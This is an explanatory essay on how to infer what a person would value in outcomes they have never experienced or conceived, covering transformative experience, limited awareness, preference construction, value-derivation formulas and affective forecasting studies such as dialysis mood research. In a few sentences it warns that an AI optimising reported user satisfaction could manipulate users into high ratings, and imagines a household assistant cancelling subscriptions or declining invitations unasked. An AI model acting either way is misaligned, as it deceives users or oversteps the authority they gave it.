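# How to judge what a person would value in situations they have never met or cannot imagine

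## What is an outcome one cannot imagine, and why would an AI have to judge one?

People mostly judge outcomes of a kind they have met before, such as a meal, a job, a new neighbour or a tax rise. But a person may never have lived through anything like some outcomes, may never have thought of them, or may be unable to understand them. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can rationally favour or reject such an outcome, and economists and psychologists study how far people's words and choices show what they want even in familiar settings. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) came to the problem for a practical reason. Many of them want systems that act on human values, and a powerful enough system will sooner or later have to choose among outcomes on which its users have no opinion.

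### The terms, in one example

Ruth says she wants to read more. Every evening she watches videos.

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, such as "Ruth reads for an hour tonight", which a person may favour or disfavour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) treats an outcome more formally, as the set of all the fully detailed possible worlds that fit the description. The set for Ruth's hour of reading includes worlds where her novel is gripping and worlds where it is dull. Someone who favours an outcome under a short description may therefore not have considered all the possibilities it includes.

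A *preference* ranks one outcome over another. A *value* is what a person cares about and would give as a reason for the ranking. Ruth might cite curiosity, or the pleasure of a long story. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes a definition from technology design on which values are "what is important to people in their lives", but notes that philosophers generally use the word to mean what ought to be promoted in the world. De Font-Reaulx lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value".

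Ruth's *stated preference* is what she says she wants, whether in an answer, an instruction or a rating. Her *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from her choices. She says she wants to read more, but her choices favour videos. Inferring what she wants from those choices is less reliable than it seems. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists five things that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that play out over time. Ruth's evenings plausibly involve three of these, since the next video starts by itself, somebody profits from recommending it, and the rewards of a long novel come late. Unfamiliar outcomes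 usually involve complexity, limited experience or both, so these two factors will matter more there.

Her *idealised preference* is what she would want under better conditions, such as full information or long reflection. Nobody can infer it from her viewing history. After thinking it through, Ruth might want the books. Or she might conclude that she is tired in the evenings, that the videos rest her, and that she wanted to read mostly to seem well read.

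Suppose a company offers to give Ruth, overnight, the memory of a book she has never opened. She has no experience of this, no past choice to go by and probably no settled opinion, which makes it a *novel situation*. *Extrapolation* means inferring from her known values how she would or should judge it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar process for concepts and goals, extending them safely from the context in which they were defined to a more general one. Before the offer, Ruth never had to say whether she wants to know the stories or to have an hour of quiet attention, and the offer would give her only the first.

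### Four obstacles to imagining an outcome

Some outcomes involve an experience the person has not had. The standard example is eating durian, a notoriously smelly fruit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats the usual reports, which compare it to dead rats and describe people as loving or despising it, and holds that a newcomer cannot learn from such testimony what durian tastes like or how she will value the taste. Becoming a parent adds a second difficulty, because it can also change what the person cares about.

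In decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, a person lists the possible outcomes of each act, assigns each outcome a value and a probability, and takes the act with the highest expected value. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015) that a childless person cannot assign the value if she is deciding by what parenthood would be like for her. Paul compares her to Mary, the neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary does not know whether seeing red will bring her joy or fear, and even if she could learn that it would be joy, she would still not know what that joy is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy’s *Transformative Experience* describes critics’ replies that caring for a much younger sibling, or simply having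 a good imagination, can give a person partial knowledge of what parenthood is like. It adds that such replies look weakest when someone gains or loses a whole sense, as when a blind person comes to see.

A person who has never eaten durian can still list eating it as a possible outcome, but other outcomes are left out because nobody making the decision has thought of them. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give an example in *Beyond Uncertainty*. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative, and the climate played no part in the decision. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could change the climate, but relatively few people knew of the damage until the 1970s. Iceland now gets about 55% of its energy from hydropower and about 2% from coal, against global averages of 6% and 25%.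 The decision was arguably right, but the people who made it did not have the climate in mind, which was one of the best reasons for it.

Steele and Stefánsson call this condition limited awareness. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision immediately, without more evidence or reflection. Limited awareness therefore includes both ordinary absent-mindedness and missing concepts. The two are worth distinguishing because a reminder is enough for someone who has overlooked a familiar risk, but it would not have helped the early industrialists, whose science gave them no grasp of a planet-wide greenhouse effect.

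An experience one has not had may also be harder to separate from an outcome one has not thought of than the examples suggest. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in the later article *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that the prospective parent's trouble is a kind of limited awareness. She does not know what the possible experiences are, let alone which one she will have. There may be, for instance, a state of fatigue she has never distinguished, in which a person is exhausted but functions reasonably well. They suggest that she add "something else" to her list of possibilities, and they think, against Paul, that she can still reason about what that entry is worth.

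A city choosing between two designs for its transit system may find them hard to judge because there is too much information to take in, even though everyone knows what buses and fares are and what it is like to wait in the rain, and the engineers can write everything down. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives transit design as an example of a task for which human judgment cannot provide the training signal, meaning the labels or scores from which an AI system learns. The paper explains that in tasks "beyond human scale", a single person cannot make sense of enough of the material to judge how well the system has done. One can sometimes wait for the results, as one might judge an economic policy by several years of growth, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that.

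Christiano and colleagues proposed having a person break a hard question into easier ones, let copies of the AI answer those, and combine the answers. The AI is then trained on the combined answers so that it can help with harder questions in the next round. They tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program stood in for the person, and they said the experiments did not show whether people can break up real problems in this way. Seven years later, in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) still treated it as a hypothesis that solutions which fit human values part by part will fit them as a whole, and they called for researchers to measure whether it holds. Doubting this seems natural to me, since a resident might approve of every bus route and still dislike the city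 they produce.

Other outcomes are easy to picture, but their moral standing is unclear. Suppose a cheap way of burying toxic waste will poison a well in three hundred years. Anyone can picture the family who drink from the well, but a person may not know how much that family's claim weighs against savings today. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether an AI that serves human interests must also count the interests of animals and of people not yet born. Consulting the living will not necessarily answer this for future people. Gabriel notes that present people may care about their successors, but that this concern probably weakens as the successors become more distant. He thinks it is better to base future people's claims on those people's own value.

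These obstacles call for different kinds of help. A person can learn what durian is like by tasting it. Iceland's planners needed an idea, the city needs to be able to read and compare more, and it isn't clear that any further fact would settle the question of the buried waste. Real decisions often involve several of these obstacles at once. Solar radiation management, a proposed technique for limiting climate change, could have effects nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson say that even its proponents admit present science can't predict its global consequences. Many of the people who would live with the results also do not exist yet.

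### Why an AI needs a value for such outcomes

De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had a chance to show this, for instance by running away from one, so a complete record of his behaviour towards scorpions would be empty. Everyone's record has similar gaps, because people show attitudes to only a small set of outcomes. An AI acting for a person needs a value for many more, and de Font-Reaulx calls this mismatch the value generalization problem.

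How many more outcomes a system must judge depends on what it can do. If it can only choose the next song, it only needs to know about music, and it can fill gaps in one listener's record using other listeners' records, as Spotify does. A system that could cause or prevent a catastrophe needs to represent how people would value that catastrophe, and if nothing like it has ever happened, there are no other records to use. So as a system's abilities grow, it has to judge more outcomes, and more of them are far from anything people have said or done. Ruth's video service only has to rank videos. A household assistant that controls her money, calendar and correspondence could get her reading by cancelling her subscriptions, turning down invitations on her behalf or negotiating shorter hours with her employer, and she has told it nothing about any of these.

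Earlier tools did not raise the difficulty in this form because, as Gabriel and Ghazavi observe, a tool like a hammer cannot respond to its surroundings, let alone make a decision. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that even a simple switch introduces a degree of freedom, something that can go more than one way and so needs somebody to control it. These freedoms multiply in a large network of switches, and AI systems that learn from their environment sometimes find solutions, or fail in ways, that surprise their designers. A capable system may therefore itself produce the outcome nobody had thought of. Speed adds to the difficulty. Gabriel argues that people may be unable to continuously direct a system that works much faster than they do, so it will have to decide well by default in situations for which nobody gave an instruction or even formed a clear intention.

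A system that compares two plans without a value for a side effect of one of them in effect judges that side effect to be worth nothing, unless its designers have given it some reason to stop and ask. Substituting whatever happens to be measurable is also unsafe. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a designer who cares about long-term benefit to society but has no measure of it, and so uses the satisfaction that users report. A system that pushes hard enough on that number may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

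### Three questions about the same person

A claim about how Ruth "would value" the overnight novel could answer any of three questions, which people often confuse.

One question is what Ruth would actually say or choose. The answer is a prediction that anyone could, in principle, check by making her the offer, although her words and her choice may disagree, as they already do about reading.

Another question is what she would endorse after reflection. Giving her facts and time might bring an observer closer to the answer, but nobody can observe the finished reflection. Some proposals for AI still aim for this answer. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further.

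The remaining question is what would be good for her. Gabriel reports that the most common accounts of well-being include things we can check without asking what a person wants, such as health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth.

What a person would choose can differ from what he would endorse if his beliefs were true, and both can differ from what is good for him. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. An accurate prediction is that he will light the next cigarette, though with true beliefs he would not want it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. If the smoker instead knows all the medical facts and still wants to smoke, prediction and endorsement agree, but his health suffers just as much. Gabriel takes from David Hume the general point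 that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including one that harms the person who has it. Some philosophers reject this separation between endorsement and well-being because they hold that well-being consists in the satisfaction of a person's desires, so they count the informed smoker's wish towards his good.

People can also err by wanting too little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others do. An AI could predict their modest requests perfectly and still serve them badly. In Ruth's case, an AI that predicted her choices perfectly would line up another video, but we couldn't tell from its accuracy whether she would endorse spending the evening that way or whether it did her any good.

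All three questions are about one person, and we could answer all of them without knowing what that person owes to others. As Gabriel remarks, stealing may be in someone's interest even if they are not entitled to steal. The same problem arises with the buried waste, because the family at the well has claims that do not depend on what anyone alive today would choose, endorse or benefit from.

Unfamiliar outcomes also complicate the question of what a person would say, which looked easiest to check. If parenthood changes what a person cares about, her answer the year before the birth may differ from her answer the year after, and a prediction can be right about one and wrong about the other. Whoever makes the prediction has to specify which answer they are predicting.

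## Can a person have a preference about something they have never experienced or conceived?

Anyone who predicts how a person would judge an unfamiliar outcome assumes that there is a judgment to predict. Does a woman who has never tasted durian, or never heard of it, already rank it above or below mango? Some philosophers think she does, as a disposition, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. De Font-Reaulx adds that an observer can often work out what she would favour from other things she cares about. Many psychologists who study judgment think instead that people often have no preference about an unfamiliar thing until somebody asks, and then form one.

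A clumsy question can lead her to misreport a preference she already has. If she has none, the question helps to create one, and nobody can show that her answer is wrong by comparing it with an earlier preference.

### A disposition that nothing has triggered

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), defined a value, roughly, as anything we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition needs an account of what valuing is and which conditions are ideal, and Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, sets out Lewis's account. To value a thing is to desire to desire it. Ruth, who says she wants to read but spends her evenings on videos, may desire the videos while desiring to desire the books. If so, she values the books rather than the videos in Lewis's sense. Conditions are ideal when the person has imaginative acquaintance with the thing,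 meaning that she imagines it fully enough to grasp what having it would be like. "We" may cover everyone who shares the disposition or, at the limit, only the speaker.

Lewis used "value" to mean the thing worth wanting, and he reduced facts about value to facts about our psychology. But he denied that our beliefs about value are automatically true. Ruth can be wrong about her own values, because what she would desire to desire after vivid acquaintance may differ from what she thinks now. She can also have values, in Lewis's sense, that she has never heard of.

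In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this idea to defend an interest in posthuman lives, meaning lives with much longer spans or much greater powers of thought and feeling than any human now has. He argued that some posthuman ways of living may already be values for us because of our present dispositions, even though we lack the faculties to appreciate them. This was his reply to the objection that nobody can want such a life because nobody can picture it. If he is right, exploring these ways of living would not require us to give up what we care about now. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari argues that the wider argument, that people should become posthuman because it would be a better state, fails on several counts.

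A different objection draws on Lewis's own essay on experience, in which he remarked that he had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, and that no amount of instruction would teach him what it tastes like. If he was right, nobody can be fully acquainted with Vegemite without eating some. Eating it changes a person only slightly, so it seems fair to say that a man who would love Vegemite at first bite is disposed to love it. Acquaintance with a posthuman sense or a thousand-year friendship would require far larger changes. A lump of iron would float if someone beat it into a hull, but we don't usually say that the lump is disposed to float. It is similarly unclear whether a posthuman's delight reveals a disposition of the original person or only one of the being who replaced her. Ideal advisers, imagined as fully informed versions of a person, raise the same difficulty.

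So the dispositional view seems plausible when the person would need only a taste of something or a clear explanation to form the preference, and much less so when she would have to change fundamentally. It also leaves open how anyone could find out what she is disposed to want without bringing the outcome about.

### Preferences that follow from other values

De Font-Reaulx starts from the dispositional view that a person's valuation of an outcome is how they would judge it if they encountered it. He adds a method for working out that valuation in advance. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from the assumption that the cousin cares about being healthy and not being stung, without any record of how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

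In the same way, a woman called Miriam may care about being vaccinated only because she cares about not having the flu. De Font-Reaulx represents the value of an outcome *o* to a person as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is whatever value the person places on *o* for its own sake. Each *x* is another outcome that *o* makes more or less likely, and Impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*:

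Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(not x)P(not x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|not o) + V(not x)P(not x|not o)]

P stands for the person's own probabilities. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. Counting only the flu, her expected value is −100 × 0.1 = −10 with the vaccine and −100 × 0.3 = −30 without it, so the vaccine's impact is +20. If she is indifferent to vaccination in itself, +20 is also its total value to her. If she dislikes the injection by 2 points, the total falls to +18.

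Since the probabilities are Miriam's own, her mistakes affect the result. If she believed that the vaccine raised her risk from 0.3 to 0.4, the same dislike of flu would give vaccination a value of −10. An observer deriving her preference therefore has to know what she believes as well as what she cares about.

The probabilities must also reflect causes, not just correlations. If most vaccinated people are nurses, who catch more flu than other people, someone who compared flu rates between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated might conclude that vaccination is bad for Miriam. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what would happen if the outcome were imposed on Miriam's world from outside with everything before it held fixed, which researchers on causation write as do(o). Because the formula measures a difference, someone whose risk is already 0.1 gains nothing from the vaccine, even though her position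 afterwards is worth −10, the same as Miriam's.

An observer who sees Miriam get a flu shot can also reason backwards, concluding first that she values being vaccinated and then that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that AI researchers have neglected this step because they usually represent a person's wants with a utility function, a list of numbers that ranks outcomes but doesn't include why one ranks above another. A system that learned only that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding would have no reason to wash its hands before handling her food.

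The formula cannot derive r(o), how much a person likes or dislikes an outcome for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. An observer can therefore derive that Miriam would avoid a durian that might poison her, but not whether she would enjoy the taste of a safe one. Many of the unfamiliar outcomes that worry people most can still be judged, because they are bad for ordinary reasons. No one has lived through the collapse of every food supply on Earth, but almost anyone's attitude to it follows from a wish to eat and to see their family eat.

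De Font-Reaulx also claims that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that people compute expected values in a common currency. That evidence concerns how people often choose. It does not show that each person's values form one tidy structure from which two observers would derive the same answer, and his paper does not test whether they would.

### Preferences that a question helps to create

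In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extremes in what researchers assume about people's values. At one extreme, they assume that people have articulated values, meaning a ready answer to nearly any question about what they want, so the researcher only has to ask without distorting it. At the other, they assume that people have only a few basic values and must work out what those imply for any more specific question. The wording of the question can then change their answer. Fischhoff also allowed for positions in between, in which people have stable views on some matters and only part of a view on others.

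The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from the gambling experiments of Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who later edited the collection *The Construction of Preference* (2006). They offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet gave a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a larger prize. When people chose between the bets, they often took the one with the better chance of winning. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the one with the larger prize, so they seemed to rank each bet above the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing pay more attention to the chance of winning. They found the same pattern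 in a Las Vegas casino, among gamblers playing with their own money.

This is awkward for a simple dispositional view. The gambler is disposed to prefer the likely win when choosing between the bets and the long shot when pricing them, and nothing about her determines which preference is her real one. If a philosopher replies that neither setting is ideal, the answer then depends on which conditions count as ideal, and people disagree about that.

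The bets are also simple, with their odds and prizes printed in front of the person, so we would expect answers to be at least as unstable when someone judges an outcome she barely understands. Some preferences stay the same however we ask, though. Macron's cousin will reject the scorpion whether we ask him to choose, name a price or rate his enthusiasm out of ten, because he has a strong aversion to being stung. If several fair ways of asking produce the same answer, it matters little whether the person already had the preference or formed it on the spot. If the answers differ, as they might over Ruth's offer of an overnight memory of a novel, there may be no hidden preference for an observer to discover.

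### Paul's argument, step by step

Paul's case of the prospective parent, who cannot tell beforehand how good or bad having a child will be for her, raises a different doubt. Paul separates two things that an experience can do. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something, such as the look of red, that she could not have learned without it. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or what it is like to be her. Tasting Vegemite is normally only the former. A civil servant who moves into finance and slowly comes to care about money may undergo the latter without meeting any experience that is new in kind. Paul thinks that having a first child is usually both. Her central argument depends only on what the parent can't yet know, and Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reconstruct it along these lines:

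1. Some choices, including whether to have a child, may lead to an epistemically transformative experience.
2. Before having such an experience, a person does not know what it will be like.
3. If she does not know what it will be like, she cannot rationally judge how good or bad it will be for her.
4. If she cannot judge that, she cannot rationally choose between an act that may lead to the experience and one that will not.

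Paul criticises people who decide whether to have a child by what parenthood would be like for them. She does not conclude that such choices can never be made rationally. She notes that people once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and her argument does not apply to those reasons. Similarly, a tourist who would earn a large sum for trying Vegemite can rationally eat it for the money, however it tastes. But Paul thinks the experience of having a child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs every other consideration.

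Paul argues that decision theory's rules for people who know very little don't require probabilities but still require values for the possible outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can follow the maximin rule and order the dish whose worst version is least bad, probably the steak, or follow the maximax rule and order the dish whose best version is best. She can use either rule because she has eaten good and bad seafood before and can compare them with a steak. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite or anything like it can't assign a value to either the best or the worst case.

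### Other people's experience as evidence

Dougherty and colleagues point out that the argument would apply to almost any choice, since almost any choice has some chance of leading to a new experience, such as a first heartbreak or a first ride in an aeroplane. Suppose Mary, the scientist raised without colour, has left her room and someone asks her on a date. The date might, with some tiny probability, lead to parenthood. If she can't put a value on parenthood, she can't calculate the expected value of the date either. This makes the argument harder to accept as a special warning about major life decisions, though it doesn't show which step is faulty. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul has since narrowed her interest to high-stakes cases.

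They mainly attack the inference from not knowing what an experience is like to being unable to judge its value. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement and don't know what it is like, but they know it would be terrible. Mary, who has read about it, can know this too. In another of their cases, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" where visitors undergo a very rare experience. Thousands have entered, every one of them greatly valued it, and admission is free. Mary can't imagine what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to go in.

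Testimony and behaviour can both provide such evidence. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but a person who sees one race into the sea after a ball, tail wagging, can tell that it is enjoying itself. Experience of similar things is also evidence. Mary can learn that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and if soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies have all disgusted her, she has grounds to expect that Vegemite will too. A kindergarten teacher who delights in children and doesn't mind the mess has some evidence that they would enjoy being a parent.

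Paul anticipated part of this. She thinks that looking after other people's children differs in kind from having one's own, partly because pregnancy and birth bring hormonal changes that babysitting does not. But the teacher needs only a partial resemblance to make a rough estimate. Paul also grants that if a perfect physical duplicate of a woman had a child and reported what value to assign to the experience, the woman could use that report in an ordinary calculation. This concession seems to matter more than she allows. Elsewhere in the same article, she doubts that even a duplicate could convey what having a child is like, so the two remarks together imply that a person can learn the value of an experience without learning what it is like. The dispute is then about how closely other people resemble the person deciding.

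Other people's experience of parenthood may not be a close enough guide to what one's own would be. Paul sorts people into parents who are better off than they would have been without children, parents who are worse off, and the corresponding groups among the childless, and a person would like to know which group she would join. The surveys Paul cites mostly don't show that parents fare better. Parents with children at home were less satisfied on average by many measures, and people who had never had children were about as satisfied as those whose children had grown up and left. A 2013 study found that fathers were more satisfied with life than childless men, but it found no such advantage for mothers. A woman can't learn from these averages how she would have fared with and without children, and the people who became parents were not a random sample of the population.

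Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence of this sort is sparse and messy, but they deny that the novelty of the experience explains the difficulty. Someone walking home under grey clouds knows what it is like to get wet and what it is like to stay dry, but not which will happen. Someone who wonders about a bat's echolocation may have only one experience in mind and no idea what it is like. Decision theory is meant for the walker's kind of ignorance, and much of Mary's uncertainty about seeing red is of that kind too. This reply seems right to the extent that Mary can list her possible reactions and has some evidence about how likely each one is.

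### Uncertainty about one's own utilities

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew shows how one might reformulate decision theory to meet Paul's challenge. He treats a person's ignorance of her own utilities, the numbers that represent how good each outcome is for her, as one more uncertainty about the world. She does not know what utility durian will have for her, but she can list the possible values and give each a probability. In a later paper, he calls this approach the Fine-Graining Response.

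Suppose a traveller has no idea what durian tastes like, but thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it will be worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it will be worth −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. A mango, whose taste she knows, is worth 3 to her, so she should try the durian.

The result depends heavily on the odds. Dougherty and colleagues discuss a simplified case in which half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. With our traveller's utilities, even odds would give durian an expected value of 2.5, and she should buy the mango. The two fruits tie when her chance of liking durian is 8 in 15, or about 0.53. If she can say only that the chance is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, durian's expected value could be anywhere between 1 and 7, and the calculation doesn't settle which fruit she should buy. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed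 a decision theory that allows utilities to be indeterminate, which might suit someone who has no definite number to enter.

Paul objects to the values assigned to outcomes as well as to their probabilities. Labelling a possible outcome "Vegemite tastes delicious" does not help, she argues, because a person also has to know how intense the deliciousness would be. The natural reply is to divide the possibilities further. The traveller could replace her 0.6 chance of +10 with a 0.3 chance of +16 and a 0.3 chance of +4, and the total would still be 4. She would need some way to place these numbers on the same scale as the mango's value. People who have eaten both fruits can help, for instance by telling her how many mangoes they would give up for one durian. There may be no such simple comparison for parenthood, in which case the numbers seem more precise than anything the person deciding believes.

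*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), a blog post, distinguishes decision theory as a requirement of rationality from decision theory as advice. Someone can use the rule "choose the act with the greatest expected value" to assess a choice after the fact, whether or not the chooser calculated anything. Only a person who follows the rule as advice needs access to her own probabilities and utilities, and Paul mainly challenges this use of the theory. Paul notes that decision theorists often use the theory to evaluate choices rather than to guide them. This defends the theory more than it helps the prospective parent, who wanted guidance. Many authors have since answered Paul, and Villiger (2024) counts Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) among them.

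### Authenticity and discovery

Paul's deeper worry is that a person who decides from other people's reports gives up her own perspective. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but stays childless purely because the statistics favour it. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own sense of what she wants plays no part in the decision. *Transformative Experience* (2014) develops this worry into a point about authenticity, that a person should shape her life from her own perspective and not defer to survey results.

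Dougherty and colleagues don't find Sally bizarre, because she has changed her mind after receiving evidence about whether parenthood would satisfy her preferences. They say authenticity may well require a person to aim at her own satisfaction, but it doesn't require her to use her own imagination to find out what would satisfy her. A person who enters the Mystery Closet because of other visitors' reports is still trying to please herself.

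The distinction answers the charge that Sally has ignored her own wants, but part of Paul's worry remains. If someone asks Sally why she lives as she does, she can say only that people like her tend to prefer it. She can't point to anything in the childless life that she cares about. Many people would mind choosing a career or a family this way, though few would mind choosing a fruit.

Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery. A woman who can't judge what parenthood will be like can still know whether she wants to find out, and whether she wants to become the person it would make her. She has these preferences now, so she can act on them without pretending to foresee the result.

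Choosing an experience for what it would reveal works well for a first durian, but it is not a complete guide to choice, since torture is also new to most people and would also reveal something. People who decline to learn what torture is like have already judged, from testimony, that the experience would be worse than not knowing. Discovery can then be one reason for an act, perhaps a large one, considered alongside an estimate of how the experience will go. This approach also leaves out other people, such as a child, whose interests do not depend on what her parents hoped to learn about themselves.

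### When the chooser will want different things

None of these replies settles what to do when the experience will change what the person wants. Paul (2014) introduces this problem in a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, by imagining that you have a one-time chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and family have done it, and they tell you it is the best thing that ever happened to them.

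This testimony is very strong evidence about whether you would be glad to have become a vampire, but it comes from people who now have a vampire's tastes. Suppose you rate life as a vampire at −10 today and would rate it at +10 a week after the change, while you rate staying human at 0 both times. More testimony will make you surer of both vampire ratings, but today's will still favour staying human and the later one will still favour becoming a vampire.

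*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), the sequel to the earlier post, argues that standard decision theory has no rule for which utilities to use now if you know that yours will soon reverse. Sometimes the present set seems right, sometimes the later one, and sometimes both. For example, someone who shops after a large lunch should buy for the appetite she will have at dinner, but someone offered a pill that would make her enjoy cruelty should judge the pill by what she cares about today.

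In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposed that a person should combine the utilities of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. If becoming a vampire has a utility of −10 for today's self and 10 for next week's, it scores 0 with equal weights, the same as staying human. With three-quarters of the weight on today's self, it scores −5. The hard part is choosing the weights, because they express how far a person should defer to someone she has not yet become.

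Deriving the value of an outcome has the same problem. De Font-Reaulx's formula calculates it from values the person already holds, and the experience may change those values. Dougherty and colleagues are right that preference change is an old problem for decision theory, but that doesn't make it any easier for the person deciding.

### Outcomes missing from the list

The traveller at the fruit stall did not know how she would react to durian, but she knew the possible reactions. If she had never heard of food allergies, a severe allergic reaction would be missing from her list of possibilities, rather than listed with a low or zero probability. In the usual account of learning, evidence shifts probability only among the possibilities a person has already listed, so she would have no way to add it.

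Then somebody tells her that such reactions exist. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule, reverse Bayesianism, for adding a possibility that a person had not conceived of. The new possibility gets some probability, and the probabilities of the old ones shrink but keep the same ratio. If she gives a severe reaction a probability of 0.05, her 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.57 and 0.38, still three to two. If the reaction would be worth −100, the expected value of durian is 5.7 − 1.9 − 5, or −1.2, and she should now take the mango instead.

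Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), argue that the ratios need not stay fixed, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. Suppose the traveller had never considered that the stallholder might pay customers to praise the fruit. Once she thinks of this, she has reason to lower her chance of liking durian relative to her chance of disliking it, but the rule does not allow this.

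Either way, the rule applies only after someone has thought of the new possibility. Before then, a person can at most use Steele and Stefánsson's entry for "something else". They note that people seem to learn where surprises are common. A surgeon planning a routine operation has less reason to expect one than a chemist releasing a new compound into the sea. This knowledge helps people decide how cautious to be, but the chemist still doesn't know what the surprise would be, so she can't assign a probability to the particular harm or derive anyone's attitude to it.

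A person may still have a disposition towards an outcome that nobody has conceived, and may well reject the outcome once someone describes it. Until then, the disposition cannot guide a choice. Even a description may not be enough to make the person reject it. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, so he had conceived of the outcome that Iceland's planners left out. But he looked forward to it, because he expected it to bring a better climate to the colder regions.

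## How well do people foresee what they would value?

Arrhenius could describe a warmer planet in some detail and still misjudge how welcome it would be. Psychologists study smaller mistakes of this kind in research on *affective forecasting*, or predicting one's own feelings. They ask people how they would feel in a situation and compare the answers with the feelings of people who are in it. Predicting what you would feel isn't quite the same as predicting what you would value. Ruth, for example, could enjoy an evening of videos and still think she had wasted it. But people deciding about an unfamiliar life often have little to rely on except how they imagine it would feel.

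Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the early work, divide a forecast into valence (whether the feeling will be good or bad), the specific emotion, its intensity and its duration. The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that people predict valence very accurately. However, in a study of kidney patients, healthy people got even the valence wrong.

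### Imagining life on dialysis

Dialysis keeps people with kidney failure alive by filtering their blood through a machine, usually for about three hours, three times a week. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. The healthy people may have been mistaken, or the patients may have overstated how well they were doing. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues tried to find out which by recording people's moods as they occurred (*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, 2005).

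The researchers matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people by age, race, sex and education, and everyone carried a palmtop computer for a week. It beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute or two-hour stretch, and participants rated their mood just before the beep from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Patients responded 39 times on average and healthy people 43 times. At the end of the week, the healthy people read a description of a dialysis patient's life, imagined being that patient, and estimated what share of the time they would spend in each mood. The patients did the same, and also estimated their moods in a life without kidney disease. The researchers converted these shares into averages on the same scale.

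| Average mood, from 2 to −2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined, on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined, never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected that on dialysis their average mood would be bad, about 1.2 points below their measured mood. Dialysis patients were in a fairly good mood, only 0.13 points below the healthy group, and the difference was not statistically significant. With a sample this small, the true gap could be perhaps 0.3 points, but that would still be much smaller than the drop healthy people expected.

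The patients made the opposite error. They predicted that without kidney disease they would average 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people actually averaged. They misjudged good health even though they had once been healthy, whereas Paul's argument concerns experiences a person has never had. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have imagined the temporary relief of getting off dialysis rather than the ordinary weeks that would follow.

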